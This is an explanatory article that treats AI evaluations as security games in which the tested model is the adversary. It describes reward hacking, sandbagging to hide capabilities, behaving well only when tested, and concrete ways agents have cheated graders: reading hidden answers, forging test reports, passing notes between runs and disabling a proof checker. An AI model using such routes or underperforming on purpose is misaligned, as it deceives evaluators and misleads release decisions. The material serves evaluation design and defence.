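# AI evaluations as security games against the system being evaluated

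## Security games and AI evaluations: the basic ideas

An AI evaluation is a test that developers, government institutes or outside researchers run on an AI system to find out what it can do and how it behaves. A security game is a precisely specified contest between a challenger and an adversary, which cryptographers use to define what "secure" means for a cipher, a digital signature or a voting scheme. The two subjects developed separately, but they are now connected because current AI systems can act during a test. They run code, search the web and open files, and some of these actions can change the score without changing the ability it should reflect. An evaluator who wants to trust the result therefore faces a problem that cryptographers have studied since the early 1980s, which is how a procedure can give right answers when one participant, in this case the system under test, may be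 working against it.

### Security games

Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, models a security game as an exchange of messages between two randomised programs: a challenger, which runs the cryptographic scheme honestly, and an adversary, which tries to break it. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, lists the parts that recur in such games. First, in a setup phase, the challenger typically generates keys. Then the adversary makes queries, often through an "oracle", an interface that provides one specific capability. At the end, a fixed rule returns true if the adversary has won and false otherwise.

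The adversary's access is everything it may see, query or change during the game, and a proof of security covers only that access. For example, a cipher may be secure in its game while the chip that runs it leaks part of the computation to anyone who takes the right measurements. Goldreich (2019), in *Preface to Shafi & Silvio's book*, points to research that includes such leaks in definitions of security.

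The standard example is public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt with a published key but only the holder of a matching secret key can decrypt. The game goes like this:

1. The challenger generates the two keys and gives the adversary the public one.
2. The adversary picks two messages and sends both to the challenger.
3. The challenger flips a fair coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and returns the ciphertext.
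4. The adversary guesses which message it was.

An adversary that ignores the ciphertext wins half the time, so cryptographers measure an adversary's success by its advantage, |Pr[correct guess] − 1/2|, which is the distance from that baseline. The formula uses the absolute value because an adversary that is reliably wrong has learned as much as one that is reliably right. The scheme is secure if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage. Both terms are defined using a security parameter k, roughly the length of the key. An adversary is efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in k. An advantage is negligible if, for large enough k, it falls below the inverse of every polynomial in k, as 2⁻ᵏ does but 1/k¹⁰ does not.

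The baseline varies with the game. It is usually 0 when the adversary has to produce something, such as a forged signature. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984), which introduced this way of defining security, also covers the case where the adversary must guess some fact about a message. The baseline is then the success rate of a person who never sees the ciphertext and always guesses the most likely answer. If 70% of an army's messages report no change, an eavesdropper who guesses correctly 70% of the time has only matched the baseline and has not broken the encryption.

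Letting the adversary choose both messages means that nobody has to predict what real users will send, because the definition covers the worst pair that an efficient attacker could find. The definition also rules out any scheme that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. The adversary holds the public key, so it can encrypt both of its messages itself, compare the results with what the challenger sent, and win every time. Goldwasser and Micali pointed out that RSA, the best-known public-key cipher of the day, fails for this reason, and they fixed the problem by adding fresh randomness to every encryption.

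Nobody can run every efficient adversary, so a claim of security in this sense rests on a reduction, which is a proof that whoever wins the game could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be intractable. Shoup works through one for the ElGamal cipher. The cipher uses a set of elements that can be multiplied together, and a fixed element g whose powers make up the whole set. The secret key is a random number x, and the public key is gˣ. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a new random number y and sends gʸ and gˣʸ·m. The receiver, who knows x, can compute gˣʸ from gʸ and divide it out to recover m. The cipher's security depends on the assumption that no efficient program can tell a triple of the form (gˣ, gʸ, gˣʸ) from one of the form (gˣ, gʸ, gᶻ), where z is random.

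Suppose an adversary wins the two-message game with probability 1/2 + ε. We can use it to build a program that takes a triple of unknown form and plays the challenger. The program gives the adversary the first element as the public key, receives the two messages, picks one by a coin flip, and sends back the second element together with the third multiplied by the chosen message. If the third element is gˣʸ, this is exactly the real game, so the adversary guesses right with probability 1/2 + ε. If it is gᶻ, a random element masks the message completely, so the adversary guesses right half the time. The program can therefore distinguish the two kinds of triple with advantage ε by checking whether the guess is right. If the assumption holds, ε must be negligible.

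The result is conditional, since nobody has proved the assumption. It lets users trust a short mathematical statement that many people have tried and failed to refute, instead of trusting a new cipher.

### What changed in the 1980s

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, recall that designers used to propose cryptographic algorithms on heuristic grounds, and people considered them secure until someone found an attack. In *Proofs Probable* (Communications of the ACM), the cryptographer Mihir Bellare finds it amazing that in 2,000 years people "had never seriously asked themselves what it means to break" a cryptographic system.

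Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, wanted an encryption scheme that reveals nothing about the message to an adversary who knows the algorithm and has the ciphertext. One application was poker over the telephone, where leaking a card's suit or colour ruins the game. The earlier approach required only that the whole message be hard to recover, which allows partial leaks. Richard Lipton had shown that one bit of information about each hidden card was easy to compute in an existing scheme for telephone poker. Goldreich credits Goldwasser and Micali with setting the order of work for the whole field, in which researchers first give a robust definition, then a construction and a proof that it meets the definition under better-understood assumptions.

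A few years later, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) applied the same approach to proofs in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. They study a prover with unlimited computing power who tries to convince a verifier with limited time that a statement is true. Their first condition, now called completeness, is that if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts with overwhelming probability. Their second, now called soundness, is that if the statement is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept with more than a tiny probability, whatever strategy it uses. The completeness error is the probability that the verifier rejects honest, correct work. The soundness error is the largest probability with which any allowed adversary can get a false result accepted.

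Their first example shows how a weak party can check a strong one. A number is a "residue" if it is the remainder of some perfect square on division by a fixed modulus. The prover claims that a certain number y is not a residue. In each of n rounds, the verifier secretly flips a coin and sends a random residue on heads, or a random residue multiplied by y on tails. The prover must then say how every coin landed. If the claim is true, the multiplied numbers are not residues, so a powerful prover can always tell the two kinds of message apart and the completeness error is zero. If the claim is false, multiplying by y gives just another random residue, so the prover can only guess. It guesses all n flips correctly with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is below one in a million at 20 rounds.

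As Goldwasser and colleagues remark, the verifier needs to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses. It doesn't need to trust the prover or know the prover's program. In this protocol it must also keep the tosses secret, because a prover that could see them would pass every time, whatever the truth about y.

### What an AI evaluation consists of

A capability test measures what a system can do when it tries, such as fixing a bug or breaking into a computer. A conduct test measures what it does when it has a choice. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) includes a conduct test that uses harmless questions. The model answers them under two prompts, one of which includes a warning that scoring above a stated threshold will prevent its deployment. The relevant result is the difference in accuracy between the two prompts, much more than the score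 on either one.

Many recent capability tests are agent benchmarks, which are collections of tasks for a model that works over many steps with tools. Each task has an environment and a grader, which decides whether an attempt passes. The cyber tests in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), are typical. The environment is a simulated computer system, and the model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in it, by reverse-engineering programs or exploiting security flaws. The grader can be simple because it only has to compare the model's answer with the correct string. In a programming benchmark, the environment is a copy of a real codebase, and the grader usually runs software tests on the model's changes.

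In each case the grader checks a stand-in for what the evaluator wants to measure. AISI wants to know whether the model can carry out the intended attack, and the string is evidence of that only if the attack is the sole way to get it. The flag is therefore hidden data, like the verifier's coins. A model that extracted it from the evaluation software would get the same score as one that carried out the attack. AISI gives every task a scope and rules that define such shortcuts as cheating, but these don't restrict the model's access, so it can still cheat. Either the environment has to block the shortcuts, or someone has to check the record of the run afterwards. AISI checks these records by hand for the capability results it publishes.

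Evaluation results affect how AI systems are released, advertised and chosen. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes tests before deployment as the core empirical method for gauging the safety of a frontier system, and refers to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In such policies, a company commits to particular safeguards once a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability, so a low score can clear a model for release with lighter protection. In other settings, a developer benefits from a high score, as when it advertises a benchmark result or a customer chooses between products. Depending on the decision, an evaluator therefore has to guard against wrongly concluding that the model can do a task, or that it cannot.

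Three terms describe how the tested model itself can produce a false result. *Reward hacking* means raising a measured score without doing the intended task. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the training method that rewards a model for successful attempts, where a loophole in a training task can earn as much reward as a real solution. *Sandbagging* means deliberately scoring below one's ability in an evaluation. A model might do this to hide a capability that would lead to restrictions on its deployment. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers another case, in which a model sandbags to hold back effort on safety-critical work such as a security review. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is in a test. This recognition doesn't falsify a result by itself, but it lets a model behave differently for the evaluator than for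 everyone else.

### A subject that can act on the test

Most testing assumes that the subject does not change its behaviour because it is being tested. An engineer who parks loaded trucks on a new bridge can safely assume this. The usual statistics depend on the same assumption. If an evaluator draws 300 tasks at random from the uses she cares about and sees no failures, she can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, because a system that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This calculation is correct as long as the system treats a task in the test as it would treat the same task in use. A system that recognises tests and behaves well only in them is certain to pass all 300, and adding more tasks of the same kind would not expose it.

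Cryptographers stopped accepting ordinary testing as evidence of security for a related reason. Boneh and Shoup (2016) write in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* that "no amount of unit testing will uncover a security vulnerability in a cryptosystem." Tests cover the cases their designer thought of, but Goldreich warns that an adversary is likely to do precisely what the designer dismissed or ignored. An agent with a command line and an internet connection has many ways to do this, and AISI reports that every model it checked for cheating attempted it at least some of the time.

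Treating an evaluation as a security game does not assume that the AI system is malicious. In a security game, "adversary" means whatever program is on the other side, and a soundness condition that holds for every prover also holds for honest and confused ones. Evaluators have come to a similar view from practice. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote in 2025 that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, so if a model passes by an unintended route, the score is wrong whether or not the model "understood" that the route was off limits.

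The analogy is weaker in other places. A cipher's designer can define exactly what winning means. But Villa and colleagues, who define games for AI systems in which the adversary is an outside attacker, concede that neither the correctness nor the usefulness of a general-purpose system's answers has an algorithmic definition. A good research plan, for example, is harder to check than a flag. Evaluators also have no accepted hard problem to which they could reduce the claim that a model did not sandbag.

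The evaluator can write down what the model may see and do, and what conclusion the result has to support. In a simple game from *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), the evaluator tests one copy of a possibly misaligned AI and then decides whether to release a second copy. The first copy's good behaviour is evidence about the second only to the extent that neither copy can tell which one it is.

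## Stating an evaluation as a game against the model

Villa and colleagues define a security game for AI systems in which an outsider attacks the model. This game has most of the parts an evaluator needs, but several of them change in an evaluation because the model is the adversary.

### A game with an outside attacker

Villa and colleagues describe an AI system as two procedures. LEARN turns data into a model over several rounds, because training has stages. INFER takes a prompt, a context (such as a retrieved document) and the model, and returns a result. A predicate φ, or yes-or-no rule, determines whether the result is valid (correct, useful and harmless) for its prompt and context.

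The first step is to define how well the system works when nobody attacks it. A system is p-complete if its results are valid with probability at least p, for any efficient way of generating prompts and contexts from the available data. A system with p = 0.95 may fail up to 5% of the time without an attack, so an attacker gets no credit for that baseline failure rate.

The adversary always chooses the prompt. A set of flags, called ATK, fixes the rest of its access. One flag lets it see the trained model and another lets it replace training data. With a third it can choose the context, and with a fourth it can query the model before it commits to a final prompt. The game then runs as follows:

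1. The challenger trains the model and gives the adversary whatever the flags allow in each round.
2. The adversary picks a prompt and, if the flags allow it, a context.
3. The challenger runs the model on them.
4. The adversary wins if φ rejects the result, unless the win was trivial.

The last condition is needed because some flags make winning too easy. An adversary who controls the training data could teach the model that elephants can fly and then ask whether they can. The wrong answer would reveal no weakness in the system. A second predicate, ψ, therefore takes the record of the whole game as input and rules out such wins.

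The adversary's advantage is Pr[adversary wins] − (1 − p). Villa and colleagues call a system secure, for a given set of flags and a given ψ, if no efficient adversary has an advantage above ε. For example, if a system is secure with p = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, no efficient adversary can raise the rate of invalid results above 6%.

*AgentSecBench* (2026) defines three narrower games of the same type, in which the adversary plants text in a document, a database record or a tool's output. The adversary may not change the model or the evaluator.

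### What changes when the model is the adversary

Villa and colleagues limit security to threats from malicious actors "other than the model itself". In their game, the challenger runs the model, and the model's answer is whatever its training produces. In an evaluation, the challenger runs the test environment and the grader, and the adversary is the model together with its tools. The evaluator therefore needs flags for access to the test rather than access to the model.

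An evaluation game also needs a grader alongside the predicate φ. Villa and colleagues state that nobody can implement φ, which isn't a problem in their game because φ appears only in the definition. But an evaluator has to return a verdict, so she writes a grader that applies acceptance conditions, which are checks that stand in for "the task was done". The grader gives the verdict, and φ determines whether it was right. The agent can exploit the difference by producing work that the grader accepts and φ rejects.

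Evaluators exclude trivial wins too, usually in a statement of scope. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) presents SplitBench, a framework for grading coding agents, and excludes passes that rely on already published answers or exploit tests too weak to catch wrong work. These exclusions can decide the outcome. In the paper's trial, 64 of 307 completed attacks passed without solving the task, but none did so through a flaw in the framework. Someone who wants to know whether the grading software can be exploited can therefore count zero wins, while a customer who reads the score as a measure of ability has to count all 64.

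### What the model can see and do

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends treating a benchmark as a system that the tested agent may attack. The evaluator then has to list the agent's access. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, worked backwards from known attacks to the boundary that each one crossed, and Houlamy and colleagues state what they assume an agent knows. Between them they cover seven kinds of access:

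- **The public task.** The agent always has the instructions and the files it needs for the work.
- **Grading code.** Houlamy and colleagues assume that the agent has read all of it, because benchmark authors publish their code and it ends up in training data. Permission to change the code is a separate and much more dangerous kind of access.
- **Hidden data.** This covers expected answers, unreleased test cases and random seeds. In one run that Zheng and colleagues describe, an agent had to work out which customer records belonged together. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the correct labels and converted them to the required format, and the grader gave it full marks.
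- **Feedback.** Scores, logs and error messages can all reveal something about the hidden data.
- **Memory across runs.** Leftover files do this, and so do shared services. Houlamy and colleagues recount that agents in OpenAI's internal tests used a package server's shared login to build a message board for passing notes between runs.
- **The network.** Even a short list of permitted sites may include one that has the answers.
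- **Code that runs during grading.** The agent has stopped by then, but the grader often has to run what it wrote. Zheng and colleagues give an example from Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The agent's submission switched off part of the checker, so the grader accepted an invalid proof although it ran in an isolated environment.

If the list omits one item, protecting the others may not be enough. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) switches two kinds of access on and off in machine-learning tasks. When the experimenters locked only the scoring code, a scripted attacker could still train on the test data, and when they blocked only the test data, the attacker could still rewrite the scoring code.

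A statement of the game should also specify the evaluator's access. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) distinguishes three levels. A passive evaluator draws test inputs at random and sees the outputs. An adaptive evaluator chooses each question based on earlier answers, and a white-box evaluator also inspects the model's parameters.

Before the current agent benchmarks, Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) argued in *Pseudointelligence* that a claim about a model's capability means something only relative to a stated class of evaluators. They compare the model g with an ideal source of acceptable answers, μ, and measure how well an evaluator e can tell them apart by |Pr[e accepts g] − Pr[e accepts μ]|. This has the same form as the advantage in the two-message game for encryption, except that the evaluator is now the one guessing. An evaluator that draws its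 questions from a fixed list can miss that a model has only learned shortcuts for those questions.

A full description of the game also includes resource limits. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Merlin-Bench, a set of tasks in which an AI agent has to convince a verifier program. Each test case includes limits on time and tools, and a run that convinces the verifier but exceeds them does not count towards the score.

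### Three games for evaluations

The following three games combine definitions from several papers; no single paper defines all three. Each game covers a different way a model can produce a false result. In each, the guarantee is that every agent in a stated class wins with probability at most ε. The class contains all agents that stay within the listed access and resource limits.

**False pass.** This game suits tests where a high score is the valuable result.

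1. The evaluator draws a task and a secret random seed, and gives the agent the public part.
2. The agent works within its limits and submits its work.
3. The grader checks the work against the hidden data and returns a pass or a fail.
4. The agent wins if the grader passes work that fails the specification φ.

The smallest ε for which the guarantee holds is the grader's soundness error. The evaluator must also state a completeness error, because a grader that rejects everything never gives a false pass.

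**Hidden ability.** Here the agent gains from a low score.

1. The evaluator sets a threshold and describes the conditions of use, including the tools, prompts and extra training that users could apply.
2. She tests the model, using whatever elicitation she has, and records its best score.
3. The challenger measures the same model under the conditions of use.
4. The agent wins if it scored below the threshold in the test but exceeds it in use by a stated margin.

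The margin makes bad luck less likely to count as concealment. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the margin is 10 points. A model that solves 60% of such tasks without concealing its ability will still score below 50 on a 100-task test about 2% of the time by chance, so 2% is the baseline for that model.

In practice nobody can carry out step 3 before release, since an evaluator who could measure the model's full ability would not need the game. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, avoid this problem by hiding the ability themselves. One team trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. A model counted as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score on some task by at least 10 percentage points, and the password could not contain any help with the task. A second team had to find the sandbaggers without the password. It had 160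 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models.

**False good conduct.** In this game the test itself can be flawless and still mislead, because the violation comes later.

1. The evaluator names the conduct that the test should rule out, such as putting deliberate security flaws into code, and sets a maximum rate for it in use.
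2. She tests the model and releases it only if she sees no violation.
3. Users give the released model its real work.
4. The agent wins if it passed the test and then exceeds the maximum rate.

In Srivastava's formal set-up, a model can win by behaving badly only on "trigger" inputs, which are rare in testing and common in use. If one test input in 10,000 is a trigger, the model passes 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time. If one input in ten is a trigger after release, the model misbehaves a tenth of the time. This can happen without a scheming model. In one of Srivastava's examples, a company tests a self-driving car on few snowy roads and then sells it to someone who lives where they are common.

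The same access has different consequences in each game:

| | False pass | Hidden ability | False good conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public task | Needed for the work | May reveal that a high score has consequences | May reveal that this is a test |
| Grading code | The agent may read it but not change it | Reveals the threshold to stay below | Reveals which violations the evaluator looks for |
| Hidden data | Must stay secret | Secrecy does not help, since anyone can answer wrongly | The evaluator must hide which inputs are tests |
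| Feedback | Helps the agent find the answers | Helps it aim at a particular score | Shows which violations go unnoticed |
| Memory across runs | Can carry answers from run to run | Can keep a false score consistent | Can tell the agent that testing is over |
| Network | Only sites that the task needs | As in use, or the score may be too low for honest reasons | As in use, or the restriction gives the test away |
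| Code that runs during grading | Can forge results | Can make good work fail | Can behave well until the check is over |
| Evaluator's access | The submitted work, perhaps with a record of the run | Prompts, internal activity, further training | Behaviour in the test, perhaps with internal activity |
| Resource limits | The agent's time, tools and number of submissions | The evaluator's hours and training data, and the resources of later users | The number of tests and the number of uses |
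| Guarantee | Every agent in the class gets failing work accepted with probability at most ε | Every model in the class hides an ability above the margin with probability at most ε | Every model in the class passes and then exceeds the maximum rate with probability at most ε |

The table also shows why one test rarely serves all three purposes. Cutting off the network stops a model from copying answers to a programming benchmark, but a model that normally has internet access can infer from the missing connection that it is being tested.

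### Every agent, or the agents someone tried

The words "every agent in the class" carry most of the weight in these guarantees. Shu and colleagues write the conditions for their verifiers with explicit quantifiers, where ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all", P is a prover, and x is the statement it tries to prove:

- Completeness: ∃P, for all true x, Pr[the verifier accepts] ≥ 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness: ∀P, for all false x, Pr[the verifier accepts] ≤ ε_s.

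Completeness requires only one prover that succeeds, so a working solution is good evidence for it. Soundness must also hold against provers that nobody has written yet, so no number of failed attacks can establish it. In Merlin-Bench, for example, an AI agent runs a reference solution for each test case to confirm that the verifier accepts it. The agent also submits some invalid proofs to confirm that the verifier rejects them, but these rejections only catch careless mistakes. The bound of 2⁻²³ on the soundness error, about one in eight million, comes from the mathematics of the protocols and holds for any prover that does not know the verifier's random seed.

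Most evaluations have no such mathematics behind them, and their designers rely on red-team trials, in which people or AI systems try to break the test. Houlamy and colleagues used a single model as the attacker, with two levels of knowledge about the grading. If the 307 completed attacks were independent draws, the calculation for 300 test tasks without a failure also applies here, and the trial is fair evidence that this attacker, with these instructions, finds a flaw in the framework less than 1% of the time.

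The test is much weaker evidence about other attackers. The instructions told the model not to try to escape its container or attack the network controls, because the model's own safeguards would otherwise have stopped the attempts. Houlamy and colleagues reviewed the code for the container and network controls separately, and they call their evidence "empirical and bounded". Taylor and colleagues likewise say that their ten models and single team of detectors give "No quantitative guarantees".

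A sample of well-behaved agents can be misleading. In *RewardHackingAgents*, ordinary agents tried to tamper with the scoring code in half of the episodes but never tried to train on the test data, while a scripted attacker trained on it whenever it could. A trial with the ordinary agents alone would have suggested that the test data needed no protection.

Benchmark designers can at least report attacks separately from ordinary mistakes. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that check the work of AI agents, and it reports the share of attack cases that each program wrongly passes separately from the program's general accuracy. That share is still an average over the attacks in the collection. The soundness error is determined by the best attack that the rules allow, which the collection may not include.

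Zheng and colleagues separate two questions that are easy to confuse in a trial: whether a task exposes a way to cheat, and whether a particular run used it. They found an honest run and a dishonest run that got the same score on the same vulnerable task. An evaluator needs to know what happened in a run to trust its score, but a guarantee about every agent requires closing the loophole even if no one has used it.

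A program explores every possible sequence of events in a simplified, finite description of an evaluation, from setup to the release of the score, and confirms that safe configurations never reach a forbidden state. This proof does not extend to the real containers and servers, which may behave differently.

The blog post *To Be or to Game* calls for a theorem of the form Pr(adversary fools the eval) ≤ ε, under stated conditions, and reports that none exists. Merlin-Bench now supplies bounds of this form for the false-pass game, on tasks where a verifier can check a mathematical claim. These bounds do not apply to tests of hidden ability or good conduct.

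### How access changes the odds

Suppose a grader has 20 hidden cases, each with ten equally likely answers, and the agent must get all of them right in one submission. An agent that guesses blindly passes with probability 10⁻²⁰. If it can read the answer file, it passes with probability 1. It also passes with probability 1, even without any correct answers, if the grader relies on a report that the agent's own code writes. Adding more hidden cases would not make either attack less likely to succeed.

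Feedback has almost as large an effect. If the agent may submit repeatedly and learns each time which cases it got right, it can give the first possible answer to every case, then the second, and so on. After nine submissions it knows all 20 answers, and the tenth passes. If each run permits only one submission, an agent that can leave itself notes between runs can use the same attack. If the agent learns only whether the whole submission passed, m submissions give it a chance of at most m × 10⁻²⁰, which is 10⁻¹⁴ for a million attempts.

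The 10⁻²⁰ figure also depends on the answers being equally likely. If the answer is "no" in 90% of the cases and the agent knows this, it can always answer "no" and pass with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

The 10⁻²⁰ figure applies only to an agent with no ability. Even with perfect secrecy, this grader's soundness error is higher, because the false-pass game includes every agent whose work fails the specification. A program that gives the right answer on 95% of inputs fails a specification that requires the right answer on all of them, but it passes 20 random cases with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 cases, the probability falls to 0.6%. The evaluator therefore has to state how wrong the work must be before a pass counts as false.

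### How many passes are real

A small soundness error limits how often failing work gets through. It does not directly give the share of passes that are real, which also depends on how often agents solve the task. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the formula. If a share p of attempts truly solve the task, the grader passes correct work with probability τ, and it passes failed work with probability f, then the share of passes that are real is

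τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose 5% of attempts solve the task, and the grader passes 99% of correct work and 5% of failed work. Of 1,000 attempts, 50 are correct and about 49.5 of them pass. The other 950 are wrong, and about 47.5 of them pass. So about 51% of the passing attempts are correct, even though the grader is right about 95% of the time. For 99% of passing attempts to be correct on a task this hard, the evaluator would have to cut the pass rate for failed work from 5% to about one in 1,900.

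More attempts do not remove the problem. Iyengar considers a system that makes several independent attempts and submits one at random from those the grader accepts. With the same numbers, the chance of submitting correct work is about 33% after ten attempts and 51% after fifty. It never exceeds 51%, because extra attempts produce false passes as fast as real ones.

Real graders can be far worse than the one in this example. *TeamBench* (2026) compared the verdicts of AI verifiers with those of a fixed grading program. The verifiers accepted 49.4% of the work the program failed and rejected 6.6% of the work it passed. If only 5% of attempts solved the task, about 9% of the attempts such verifiers accepted would have solved it.

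These calculations treat f as a fixed property of the grader, which is reasonable when failed work contains ordinary mistakes. An agent that looks for exploits can raise f. If every failing agent found an exploit that always worked, f would be 1, and the share of passes that were real would drop to 5%. This is the same as the share of all attempts that were correct, so the evaluator would learn nothing from a pass.

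## The case for securing the grader against the agent

An agent that looks for exploits can get failed work passed more often only if something it controls affects the verdict. Several groups of computer security researchers argue that evaluators should remove every such influence and design a benchmark as they would any system they expect to be attacked. Houlamy and colleagues call this adversarial measurement.

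To grade a programming task, the evaluator usually has to run the agent's code, which can do anything its environment permits, such as rewriting the tests, reading the expected answers or printing a false report of success. The evaluator can't list all such tricks in advance, and the skills that the benchmark measures are the same ones an agent needs to find new tricks. She should therefore assume that the agent knows how the grading works and controls every file, program and machine it has touched. Cryptographers similarly assume that an eavesdropper may know everything about a cipher except the key. If the score is right even for such an agent, the evaluator doesn't need to find out whether the agent was honest.

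### How graders fail

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, tested how far current benchmarks are from this standard. They built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark. The agent maps how the benchmark runs and grades attempts, searches for flaws, and then writes an exploit meant to score as high as possible without doing any of the tasks. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a tested model.

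Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks for coding, web browsing, desktop use and other agent work. It found 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark. On nine of them the exploit got nearly full marks. The flaws fall into eight classes:

- The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the grading.
- The answers are within the agent's reach, for example in a local file or a public download.
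- The grader executes code or data that the agent wrote.
- An AI model does the grading, and the agent's answer can contain instructions to that model.
- The grader looks for certain words, which a wrong answer can also contain.
- The grading logic has a gap, such as a check for something easier than the task.
- The grader believes a report from code that the agent controls.
- The agent has permissions it doesn't need, such as administrator rights or open internet access.

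The number of flaws in a class is a poor measure of the damage they do. Most flaws affect either a single task or the whole benchmark, and one flaw that affects the whole benchmark is enough for a perfect score. On six of the ten benchmarks, the main exploit relied on a shared environment, a false report that the grader accepted, or both. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, the tests run on the agent's submission and the grader reads their output. A nine-line file in the submission can change that output to a pass for almost every task.

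Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch each benchmark and ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but they reduced the share of tasks that BenchJack could fake by more than half on only four benchmarks. On the others, including SWE-bench Verified and the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, BenchJack found new exploits that worked on most tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that these flaws are "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". For instance, if the agent's code and the grader run in the same process, a patch can block one route between them, but the agent can look for another.

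The four benchmarks that improved with patching already had better isolation and stricter result formats. After three rounds, BenchJack could fake fewer than 10% of their tasks, and on two of them it no longer found a working exploit.

BenchJack is instructed to cheat, but tested models also cheat without being told to. Wang and colleagues cite a coding model that got roughly a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench by copying the official fixes from the projects' version history. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured the tendency more systematically. Thaman gave 13 models tasks that could all be solved honestly, such as searching server logs or building a data pipeline, and recorded every command and file access. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

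All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. The effect of the environment is more likely to hold for newer models. Thaman repeated the tests after protecting the files that matter for grading, hiding files the agent didn't need, checking each step and tightening the format for results. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a change easily explained by chance, so the protections did little or nothing to hinder honest work.

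Thaman also made the tasks harder without adding any shortcuts, so that the median honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including the two that had shown no exploits before. The rise for those two is small enough to be due to chance, but the pattern across all the models is not. An evaluator who sees no cheating on easy tasks therefore has little reason to expect none on hard ones, and she learns the most about a strong model from hard tasks.

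*RewardHackingAgents*, the experiment in which ordinary agents changed the scoring code in half of the episodes, also measured how much time a defense adds. Its locked settings compute the score with a clean copy of the code from outside the agent's workspace, and no tampering affected a score in those settings. The median run took 25–31% longer, but only about 2% longer for a control agent that changed nothing.

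The figure of one half is much less informative. The experiment used two small models, with about 1 and 7 billion parameters, on three tasks. It counted any edit to the scoring script as an attempt, whether or not the agent meant to cheat. The ordinary agent also came in two versions with different instructions, and the figure would be exactly one half if one version always edited the script and the other never did.

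### SplitBench: a grader that alone holds the answers

Some benchmarks move the tests to a clean machine, but this is often not enough, because the agent's code runs on that machine too. Houlamy and colleagues cite Zeng and colleagues, who moved the grader into a separate container and hardened it over several rounds. Their strongest attacker, which could read the grader's code, still succeeded in 63% of its attempts on Terminal-Bench tasks.

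SplitBench therefore separates running the tests from judging the results. Houlamy and colleagues explain this with a task from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs. The agent has to extend a small scripting language so that the expression "abcdef"[::2], which asks for every second letter, returns "ace". The original test contains both the expression and the expected value, and it runs where the agent's code runs. An agent that finds the test can make the program return "ace" for this one input, or it can take over the test program and report a success without returning anything.

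SplitBench assumes that the attacker knows everything about the grading except the hidden data and a random seed. The attacker's code may take over the environment that runs the tests, invent outputs in the right format, or send data designed to crash the grader.

SplitBench still requires the evaluator to trust that containers and virtual machines enforce the boundaries set for them, that the benchmark's authors wrote sensible tests, and that SplitBench's own components work. The last assumption is trusted less than the others, because an attack that exploits a bug in SplitBench counts as a win for the attacker. Attacks on bugs in the container software and misuse of websites that the agent may visit do not count.

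Houlamy and colleagues derive four goals from the known attacks:

- The agent and the grader run in separate environments, and the agent's work passes between them through one defined channel.
- Only the grader decides whether an attempt passes, even if the agent's code controls the environment that runs the tests.
- No test case can affect another.
- The agent can reach only the resources that a written policy allows.

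The path from the agent's files to a verdict has seven steps:

1. The agent works on the task in its own environment. It can try out the scripting language there as often as it likes, but these trials don't count.
2. When that environment has shut down, SplitBench collects the files that the agent changed in the folders meant for its work. Edited test files, running programs and altered system tools stay behind.
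3. SplitBench applies the changes to a clean copy of the original task.
4. For each test case, SplitBench starts a fresh environment without a network connection. The Oracle, the trusted program that holds the expected answers, releases only the inputs, such as "abcdef"[::2].
5. A small program called an adapter runs the agent's code on the inputs and returns whatever comes out.
6. SplitBench checks that the reply has the declared format and size.
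7. The Oracle compares the reply with the expected values, such as "ace", and decides.

The agent's code can replace the adapter in step 5 and write the reply itself. This helps only if the code can write "ace", and the environment doesn't contain that value. The code first receives the input there, can't get help from outside, and is deleted with the environment when the case ends. On a well-tested task, the code has to do the task to produce the right replies. A crash, a timeout or a garbled reply counts as a failure, so the agent can't pass by causing one.

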